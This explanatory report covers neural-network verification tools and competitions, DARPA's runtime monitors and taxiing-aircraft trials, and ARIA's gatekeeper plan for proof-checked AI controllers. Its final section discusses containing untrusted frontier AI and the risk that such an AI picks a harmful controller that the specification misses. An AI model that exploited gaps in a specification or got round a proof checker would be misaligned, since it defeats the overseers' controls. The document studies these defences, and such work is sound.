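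With a simple linear model of the cars, the controller was safe when the car in front started at 27 metres per second or more, and unsafe below that. When Tran and colleagues added a very small friction term to the model, the controller was unsafe at every starting speed they tried. They called this surprising and attributed it to the network having been trained on the frictionless model. "Unsafe" meant only that the gap between the cars became too short, not that they collided. Even so, a safety proof for the linear model would have been misleading about a slightly more realistic car. Analysing the more realistic model also took longer, with one range of starting speeds needing 346 seconds instead of 10.

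### The collision-avoidance benchmark

The standard test for verification tools comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks that took up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

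Developers had already tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters when Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the networks. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tested, averaging about 11 minutes each. Another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, took an average of two hours and 40 minutes for each of 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

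One property failed on a network for which the tool found an input where the advice disagreed with the original table, confirming a problem that simulations had also shown. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification. The successful proofs cover only single instructions, so they don't show that an aircraft that follows the instructions will avoid a collision.

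Tran and colleagues later compared several tools on the property about aircraft directly ahead, using all 45 networks and the same computer. ReluVal, another specialised verifier, was the fastest to settle every case.

| Method | Networks settled | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 |
| Marabou | 45 | 19,466 |
| NNV, exact star sets | 45 | 1,371 |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 |
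| NNV, approximate star sets | 29 | 52 |
| Zonotopes (a simpler type of set) | 2 | 3 |

The approximate methods were much faster but left many cases open. Zonotopes took three seconds and settled almost nothing.

By 2026, three tools could solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The French tool PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds, not counting start-up time. These problems appear to cover the property about distant aircraft on which Reluplex had spent hours. PyRAT had a modern graphics processor, which accounts for part of the improvement, but better algorithms must account for much of it.

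### The verification competition

Researchers set up VNN-COMP in 2020 to compare tools on common problems. XAI never achieved such a comparison for explanations. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with standard file formats and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the contest grew from seven teams in 2023 to eight in 2025. Eleven teams took part in 2026. The latest edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks.

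A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It bounds each uncertain ReLU with straight lines. In the two-unit example, h₂ can't exceed (a − b + 1) / 2, which gives

output ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1) / 2 = (a + 3b − 1) / 2 ≥ −0.5.

This bound is better than the −1 from simple ranges but still doesn't prove the property, so the tool would split the unit into cases and try again. Graphics processors can compute straight-line bounds for thousands of these cases at once.

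These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
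| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Overall it solved 94% of the problems in the main track. That percentage is weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who propose benchmarks choose problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, they removed images that a basic method could already verify.

Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It reached 97% of the winner's score and gave no answers the organisers judged wrong. NNV came fifth, and Marabou did not compete.

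Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. Some of these errors were only badly formatted counterexamples, but others were false claims of proof. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs confirmation because ACT had made errors elsewhere and the benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs, as its proposers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

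A counterexample is easy to check, but accepting a claim that none exists currently requires trusting a large piece of software. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply a *proof certificate*, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easy to check.

### What the programme paid for

Reluplex was developed outside Assured Autonomy. It appeared in February 2017, six months before DARPA announced the programme, and its acknowledgements list a grant from Intel.

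The programme paid for later work at Stanford University, where Reluplex began. Collins Aerospace, an aviation company that led a team with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, lists new formal verification methods for learned components among the team's technologies and says the programme provided part of the funding. Most of the Marabou developers named in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) were also at Stanford. The programme may well have paid for some of Marabou, but a shared university doesn't prove it. The case for crediting it with NNV and Verisig is weaker, since it rests on their dates and subject. Vanderbilt has continued to develop NNV, and *NNV3* (2026) extends it to new kinds of network.

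*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also lists the competition among the programme's efforts to build a research community. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing in 2026. The organisers acknowledge research grants from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and a different DARPA programme on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

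*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) credits Assured Autonomy with advancing formal methods, but warns that these methods are hard to scale because the number of possible states explodes. Overall, the evidence suggests that DARPA helped a young field grow but did not start it.

### How far the proofs reach

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, dates from 2014. Tran and colleagues reported in 2020 that they could analyse VGG16, so the upper limit by this measure has barely risen in six years. The small transformers are a better guide to current AI, because leading language models are also transformers. They have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, yet α,β-CROWN still could not solve 77 of 200 problems involving them.

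Guide Labs' eight-billion-parameter language model is about 58 times the size of VGG16 and 100,000 times the size of the largest of these transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite new research on verifying GPT-style models, but the competition included no such models. Although verification tools have become thousands of times faster on some problems since 2017, the assurance gap has probably widened.

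The difficulty of a proof depends on how many inputs can vary and how widely, as well as on the number of parameters. An ACAS Xu property covers a large share of all possible encounters, but the network has only five inputs. Each VGG16 property covers only small changes to one photograph, though these can affect anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. For a network the size of VGG16, nobody has proved a property that covers most of what the system will encounter.

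Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but doing so makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that no permitted change to the pixels would alter the answer.

| Permitted change per pixel (of 255 brightness levels) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
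|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 levels | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 levels | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 levels | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks that don't have to be verified do far better than this on CIFAR-10. For changes of two levels, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy slightly but lowered its certified accuracy, partly because the tool reached its 1,000-second limit more often.

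In 2017, DARPA gave bidders illustrative targets for verifying complete control systems. At the time, verification could handle systems with a little over ten dimensions, or state variables, and no learned components. By the last phase, DARPA wanted it to handle 100 dimensions and four to six complex learned components. Two of the 2026 competition's benchmarks build a machine's dynamics into the network, and they have between two and six state variables, far fewer than 100. However, competition problems must run in minutes, so they don't show the limit of what is possible.

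### No formula for a pedestrian

Even an unlimited verifier would need a specification. Engineers can write one for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For a network that processes camera images, the natural requirement is that it recognises pedestrians. The set X would then be every image that contains a pedestrian. Nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values, and such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

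The usual substitute is *local robustness*. The engineer takes a photograph that a person has labelled and asks for a proof that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. This property is precise, and checking it can reveal real faults. One traffic-sign network in the competition classified 96% of German signs correctly. But across 45 problems on this network and two similar ones, α,β-CROWN found misleading alterations for 36 and proved none of the 45 safe. A robustness proof covers only small changes to one photograph. If a pedestrian wears a different coat, the pixels change too much for the proof to apply. A related benchmark for object detection has the same limitation, since it requires only that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the same object after small changes to the image.

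Some researchers replace arbitrary pixel changes with changes that have a physical cause. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how the picture changes as the camera moves or turns. Tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera shakes.

A more ambitious method puts a second neural network in front of the one under test. This *generator* takes a few meaningful numbers and draws the corresponding image. In a benchmark based on aircraft taxiing, its inputs are the plane's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. The combined network has these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so an engineer can write a specification about positions and angles. Several tools solved all 60 problems.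 The proof covers only the images the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover a wet runway at dusk if the generator can't draw one. The generator is in effect a world model, and its omissions matter in the same way as the missing friction in the cruise-control test.

Engineers can also write partial specifications. Collins Aerospace supplied a benchmark of networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Nobody can specify the right answer for every set of sensor readings, but engineers can require that the prediction moves in the right direction when certain readings change. The benchmark has 62 problems, which also cover robustness and expected ranges. Tools proved the property in 45 of them and found counterexamples in the other 17.

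Language has the same problem as images. The safeNLP benchmark uses small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the property to be proved is that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box containing those lists. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples to 662. A counterexample in such a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The verification also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces its inputs.

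All these methods prove properties only for a set of inputs that engineers can describe. A vehicle on the road will also meet inputs outside that set, and Assured Autonomy relied on runtime monitors for those.

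## Monitoring learned components in operation, and the aircraft and vehicle trials

Assured Autonomy needed runtime monitors because its proofs, simulations and tests of learned components provided only what DARPA's 2017 briefing for bidders called "conditional evidence". For the runway network, such evidence might show that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centre line if the markings are visible and the camera images resemble the training images. The safety claim is valid only while those conditions hold, and engineers can't know in advance whether they will. Continual assurance therefore depends on a monitor that checks them while the aircraft is moving.

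The briefing gave illustrative targets. Monitoring overhead was to fall from 50% in the first phase to 10% in the last, and assurance cases were to grow from 10 pieces of conditional evidence to 1,000. DARPA also hoped to cut the number of physical trials by a factor of 1,000. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), a public report on the first phase, gives no results against these targets.

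### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the loop that Collins Aerospace built for a taxiing aircraft:

1. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller steers by that estimate.
2. Three monitors estimate the position independently. One uses GPS, another is a conventional program that looks for the painted line, and the third uses inertial sensors that track acceleration.
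3. A selector picks the most reliable monitor. GPS usually comes first, the line-finding program replaces it if GPS fails or becomes less accurate, and the inertial sensors are the last resort.
4. A contingency manager uses the chosen estimate to work out where the aircraft is and where it would stop. It then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt.
5. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal speed.

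Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. In other designs, the switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. The proofs cover the logic that decides when to intervene, but not the network, whose estimate of the aircraft's position may be badly wrong. The aircraft stays safe if the chosen monitor is right and there is still room to stop.

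According to Cofer, a potential problem with this design is that engineers may not be able to build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing, because GPS and a painted line provide independent checks on position. It is much less clear what simple program could check a network that recognises pedestrians.

### An assurance case that changes

The last part of the loop is the assurance case, the written argument that the system is safe. In principle, engineers could rewrite the whole argument as new evidence arrives. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) argues for doing this between missions, because the written argument is meant to convince people. During a mission, the system needs a number it can act on.

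The monitoring software estimates the probability that the taxiing aircraft is truly within two metres of the centre line, using the current image, the network's estimates, the aircraft's recent positions and a check for unusual images. It also forecasts this probability for the next two seconds, roughly the time the aircraft would need to leave the runway after crossing the limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the safety claim no longer holds. The system uses these probabilities to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

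The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement about how to balance safety against stopping too often. It may be too lenient when the monitor has little information. Asaadi and colleagues say that their model gives a uniform distribution over the possible positions when the data are unfamiliar. The model divides the runway's width into nine bands, seven of them within the limit. If each band were equally likely, the chance of a violation would be 2/9, or about 22%, which is below the threshold, so the claim would still hold.

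Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a similar plan by another team on the programme. When a design-time assumption no longer holds in operation, the software reassesses the level of assurance and then alerts the user or changes its behaviour.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Checking whether an image resembles the training data is harder than checking a GPS position, because nobody has a formula for resemblance. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) of Vanderbilt University addressed this problem with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that compares a new example with earlier ones. They tested it mainly on a simulated car whose network estimates the distance to a stopped car ahead so that the brakes can act in time.

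They trained the network on 8,160 images and collected another 2,040 for calibration. A second neural network gave each image a strangeness score. One version compresses an image, reconstructs it and measures the error, which should be small for familiar scenes. Another maps familiar images close to a central point and measures how far away a new one lands. The monitor then calculates

p = (calibration images at least as strange as the new one) / (all calibration images).

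If 10 of the 2,040 calibration images are at least as strange as a new image, the new image's p-value is about 0.005. An alarm threshold of 0.01 would flag it.

The threshold also limits false alarms. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has about a 1% chance of being among the strangest 1%. This is true however badly the second network measures strangeness. But the threshold does not limit how many dangers the monitor misses. A monitor that gave every image a random score would have the same false-alarm rate but would miss 99% of the unfamiliar images.

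The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the images is equally probable. Shuffled photographs meet this condition, but successive video frames don't, because each looks much like the one before. A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for a camera that takes 20 frames a second, since it would cause a false alarm every five seconds on average.

Cai and Koutsoukos therefore looked for runs of small p-values. In a simple version of their formula, each p-value multiplies a running score by

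1 / (2√p).

A p-value of 0.25 leaves the score unchanged, and larger values reduce it. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by five, so ten in a row multiply it by almost ten million. The paper averages over a family of such formulas.

The monitor gets several p-values at a time by either generating variations of the current frame or using the last few frames. Neither method fully solves the exchangeability problem. Variations of one odd frame will probably all look odd, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that p-values from successive frames may not be independent. They also set the final alarm level by searching for settings that gave short delays. The mathematical guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the alarm they used, and the evidence that the alarm works comes from experiments.

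In 108 of the 200 simulated braking runs, the rain stayed as light as it had been in training, and in the other 92 it was heavier. The monitor detected all 92 and raised between zero and two false alarms, depending on its settings. With a sample of this size, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. The average delay before an alarm ranged from 0.6 seconds to just over one second. A car at 90 kilometres an hour travels about 25 metres in one second. The researchers ended each simulation at the alarm, so they didn't test whether a fallback could have prevented a crash.

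In a second test, painted lines on the road misled a self-driving network. The monitor detected all 105 attacks, but only 69 of them caused a crash, so an unfamiliar input isn't always dangerous. A monitor that stops for every unfamiliar scene could make the vehicle useless.

Speed was another constraint. The version that measures distance from a central point took about two milliseconds per image. The reconstruction version took 75 milliseconds when it generated 20 variations, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds.

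### TaxiNet's failures and redesign

The programme's best-documented trial involved TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A hand-coded controller then uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

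In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues looked for conditions in which the taxiing system failed. Boeing didn't tell the team at the University of California, Berkeley, which images it had used for training, so the team had no hints about where the gaps in the training data were. Using a flight simulator, they varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle, with some runs beginning as far as eight metres from the centreline. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay within that distance until the 30-second run ended.

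In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55% of the time, and it left the runway altogether in 9% of runs. The researchers found three main patterns:

- **Early morning.** TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the line, apparently because of the dim light.
- **A runway intersection.** About 1,450 metres along, another runway crossed the first and interrupted its markings. TaxiNet veered off completely.
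- **Clear afternoons.** Performance rose and fell irregularly, although the runway was bright and easy to see.

The researchers traced the third pattern to the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon. When they ran the same tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the irregularities disappeared. They also repeated the failed tests using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The controller then succeeded every time, so all the failures came from the network.

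This is a better kind of counterexample than the altered pixels in most verification benchmarks, because shadows and intersections occur at real airports. It also showed the researchers what to fix, so they retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
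| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied training images. The time of day and the clouds no longer made much difference. Fixing one failure in a neural network can easily cause others, however. The final version rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions elsewhere. Another attempt, which added intersection images to an existing training set, reduced the success rate from 82% to 73%.

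Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though they note that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing didn't intend to deploy. Because the starting positions were unusually difficult, the rate is a poor estimate of how often the system would fail in normal taxiing. The training and test images also came from the same simulator, so the improvement might be smaller with a real camera.

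### Putting monitors around TaxiNet

The network still made many errors after retraining, so a monitor had plenty to catch. Asaadi and colleagues compared their monitor with the network's own position estimates in simulated conditions that were new to both. "Violations detected" is the share of cases outside the two-metre limit that each correctly identified, and "safe positions recognised" is the same measure for cases inside the limit.

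| Network's training | Test conditions | Violations detected: network | Violations detected: monitor | Safe positions recognised: network | Safe positions recognised: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
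| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

The monitor was most useful under overcast skies at 12:15, when the network detected almost none of its own violations. But the monitor also raised a false alarm for a fifth of the safe positions, and at 11:45 it missed a fifth of the violations. It is partly a learned component, because it estimates position with the help of 280 decision trees trained on about 37,000 images. The researchers left assurance of the monitor's software for later work.

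Collins tested its monitors with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the loop can contain a fault its designers expected, but the demonstration included only a few scenarios.

DARPA reports that the Berkeley, Collins and SGT teams also tested their tools with Boeing on a small real aircraft. During live taxiing, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers degraded or blocked the camera feed, the system stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. DARPA does not report the number of runs, false alarms or missed obstacles, so the trial shows that the system can work on real hardware but not how reliably.

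Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing, working with the European aviation regulator, later demonstrated a machine-learning taxi system on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site. Researchers still use TaxiNet as a test problem. In simulations for *GUARDIAN* (2026), malicious changes to the camera images could push an unprotected aircraft out of bounds, but a safety filter kept it within them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) makes formal analysis manageable by dividing the aircraft's possible positions into five bands and its headings into three. The middle band extends 1.6 metres either side of the line, so the analysis treats a perfectly centred aircraft the same as one at Boeing's 1.5-metre limit.

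### Trials on land, under water and in the air

The programme's first phase also included an off-road military vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. HRL Laboratories, working with the US Army, built a learned component that sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and obstacles. HRL combined computer-checked safety proofs with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from its mathematical model. DARPA reports that the component let the vehicle identify obstacles in its path and that the method performed significantly better than a baseline, but gives no figures.

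Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected seafloor infrastructure without a map. Learned components reportedly reduced the mission's time and energy use significantly, though again no figures were given. This result shows more about the benefits of autonomy than about the strength of the safety guarantee. Neema, the programme manager, said the technologies needed more work before deployment, including better coverage of hazards and changing environments.

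In the second phase, the aircraft work moved from taxiing to collision avoidance. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a small neural network that plans a route around another aircraft and back to the original course. It succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably unavoidable. The tests assumed that there was only one other aircraft, that it never reacted, and that the network had its exact position.

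The researchers demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021, but their paper gives no flight statistics. They conclude that the failure rate is too high for the network to work without an assurance monitor.

Monitoring is easier here than in camera-based taxiing, because the network produces a list of waypoints that software can check before the aircraft follows them. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a loop that predicts the aircraft's path under the network's plan and under a backup planner's. The loop compares each path with the other aircraft's expected path, then selects a plan. One scenario used a deliberately defective network.

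Researchers also analysed this network with Marabou and found that it always turned away from another aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. This design-time analysis identified a specific weakness for the monitor to guard against, which is how DARPA intended the two kinds of assurance to work together.

### Is this how engineers already make systems safe?

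At best, these trials showed safe operation around an unverified network, under conditions that the monitors could check. None proved that a network's perception was correct. Defenders of the approach can reply that this is normal engineering. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024) traces the term "runtime assurance" to 1999 and a framework for controlling complex software with simple software to 2001.

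Military aviation offers a good precedent for runtime assurance. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. As *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, the human pilot is the black box here, and a readable program monitors the result. Nobody has to prove how the pilot makes decisions. The paper considers runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying neural-network controllers.

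There is stronger precedent for building systems this way than for certifying them, since the same paper identifies a standard first published in 2017 as the first certification guidance of this kind. The collision system also contains no machine learning, and it can detect danger from the aircraft's position relative to the ground. A vehicle that can detect a hazard only through a camera may need a monitor as complex as the network it checks. In 2023, Cofer still expected complex vision networks to have difficulty meeting aviation's highest levels of assurance.

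## ARIA's original plan for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees

Assured Autonomy's engineers added monitors to neural networks small enough to steer one aircraft. In the thesis that launched Safeguarded AI in early 2024, David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed a similar arrangement for AI that might one day be more capable than people. Under his plan, the most capable AI would help build a narrower controller for one job, such as balancing an electricity grid, but would never act in the world directly. A *gatekeeper* would let the controller operate only with a proof that the probability of harm stays below a set limit.

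The thesis contrasts this with the usual checks on an AI model before release, in which testers put a finite list of questions to it or skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers (red-teaming). As ARIA argues there, neither gives much assurance when it finds no problem. Dalrymple wanted a condition that covers every starting situation C in an infinite set I:

for every C in I, P(the system behaves unsafely when it starts from C) ≤ p.

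The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) soon gave the general approach a name. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who had helped create Reluplex.

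The definition is looser than the name suggests, because it accepts a formal proof or a bound on the probability of harm, but also an estimate that would become correct only with unlimited computing. Later in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need more than such an estimate. ARIA's gatekeeper was at the strict end of this range because it required a proof that software could check.

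### The world model

The world model describes what could happen after each action the controller might take. For a grid, it would cover the capacity of each power line, the effect of weather on wind farms and the demand from households. Dalrymple expected AI assistants to draft much of this from scientific papers, spreadsheets and measurements. Human experts would review each change, as programmers review code. He wanted to limit these assistants to roughly human-level ability and keep any stronger AI for the later steps.

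A model can assign probabilities to some uncertain events, such as a 30% chance that the wind drops. Where there are no usable probabilities, as with how owners of electric cars will respond to an untried tariff, the model lists a range of possibilities without weighting them. In its call for theory projects, ARIA therefore asked for descriptions that define a whole class of probabilistic models, with the limit on harm holding for every model in the class.

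Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
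| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks define some human concepts | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: an automated search for failures that also uses the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

One system can combine levels: for example, an engineer might have an excellent model of a sensor but a much weaker model of the people around it.

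### The specification

In this plan, the specification covers what happens in the world model as well as what the controller outputs. The thesis gives an example that amounts to

P(the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 0.0001.

Because of the comparison with doing nothing, accidents the controller didn't cause don't count as violations. It also means that a grid controller could do nothing during a preventable blackout without violating the specification. The formula treats harm to one person the same as harm to 10,000, because it depends only on whether at least one person is harmed. Dalrymple offered it as an illustration, and a real operator would need further requirements.

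Someone also has to choose the limit. In its call on social questions, ARIA suggested adapting the risk curves used in nuclear energy and aviation, which show how often society will tolerate accidents of each size. An accident with one victim would then have a different limit from one with 10,000.

### The controller and its backup

The controller, the part that would operate in the world, would usually contain a neural network. Training would resemble ordinary reinforcement learning with an added verifier. Whenever the verifier found a situation in which the controller broke the specification, that situation would go into the training data.

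A powerful network may still be too complicated to verify. The thesis's alternative is to verify a simpler backup controller and check at every step that it could still take over:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. Software tries to prove that, after this action, the backup could still bring the system to a safe state.
3. If the proof succeeds in time, the action goes ahead.
4. If it fails or takes too long, the backup takes over immediately.

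The backup can recover at that point because the check at the previous step established that it could. If the system starts in a state from which the backup can recover, the same argument applies at every later step. The design resembles Collins Aerospace's loop for a taxiing aircraft, but it requires a proof about the backup before each action. In its call for the machine-learning work, ARIA accepted that the backup would perform the task less well in exchange for stronger guarantees.

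### A certificate worked in numbers

The untrusted AI would also supply the proof certificate. ARIA's list of certificate types included *supermartingale* certificates. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next, like the money of a gambler who plays only fair or losing games.

Suppose a controller is clearing a backlog of faults on a grid. At each step, the backlog rises by one with probability 0.4 or falls by one with probability 0.6. The job ends when the backlog reaches 0, and a backlog of 10 causes a blackout. The specification requires the probability of a blackout to be below 5% when the backlog starts at two.

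The AI proposes this certificate, which gives each backlog x a danger score:

V(x) = (1.5ˣ − 1) / (1.5¹⁰ − 1).

To accept it, a checker needs to confirm that V is never negative, that V(10) is 1 and that, for every backlog from 1 to 9,

0.4 × V(x + 1) + 0.6 × V(x − 1) ≤ V(x).

The left side is the average score after one step. At a backlog of 2, it is 0.4 × 0.0419 + 0.6 × 0.0088, or about 0.022, which equals V(2). The two sides are also equal at the other backlogs because 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 1.

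The score starts at V(2) = 1.25 / 56.7, or about 0.022, and never rises on average. Every run that ends in a blackout finishes with a score of 1, and no run has a score below 0. If more than 2.2% of runs ended in a blackout, the average final score would exceed 0.022, which is impossible. The risk is therefore at most about 2.2%, and the controller passes. This bound covers infinitely many possible sequences of rises and falls, and establishing it took nine comparisons and no simulation.

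All of this assumes that the backlog really rises with probability 0.4. If the true probability is higher, the certificate is still a valid proof about the model, but the real risk is different:

| True probability of a rise | True risk of a blackout from two faults |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.2% |
| 0.45 | 7.7% |
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 38% |

An error of 0.1 in one number of the world model makes the risk about nine times larger. Engineers can guard against this by building their uncertainty into the model. If they know only that the probability is between 0.35 and 0.45, the AI can replace 1.5 in the certificate with 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22. The new score never rises on average for any probability in that range, even if the probability changes from step to step. The bound is now 7.7%, so the gatekeeper would reject the controller even if it is safe, because the engineers don't know the probability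 precisely enough to prove it.

A real grid has continuous quantities such as voltage, so a checker can't go through the states one by one. If the score is itself a neural network, proving the inequality over infinitely many states involves the same difficulties that Reluplex and its successors face. ARIA funded a theory project led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for *temporal logic*, which can express requirements about the order of events, such as restoring power to a hospital before reconnecting a factory.

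### The checker

Finding V takes some mathematical insight, but checking it takes only arithmetic, so an AI that nobody trusts can be used to find it. A false certificate would fail the check, however the AI found it and whatever the AI was trying to achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, and ARIA wanted the checker itself to be formally verified.

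In its 2025 calls, ARIA envisaged "a secure production facility where frontier AI capabilities remain contained", with only the narrower applications leaving it. The AI would also have to prove that its solution was the only correct one. The call doesn't explain this requirement, but it would make sense as a precaution. If many controllers met the specification, an untrusted AI could choose one with harmful behaviour that the specification had failed to rule out.

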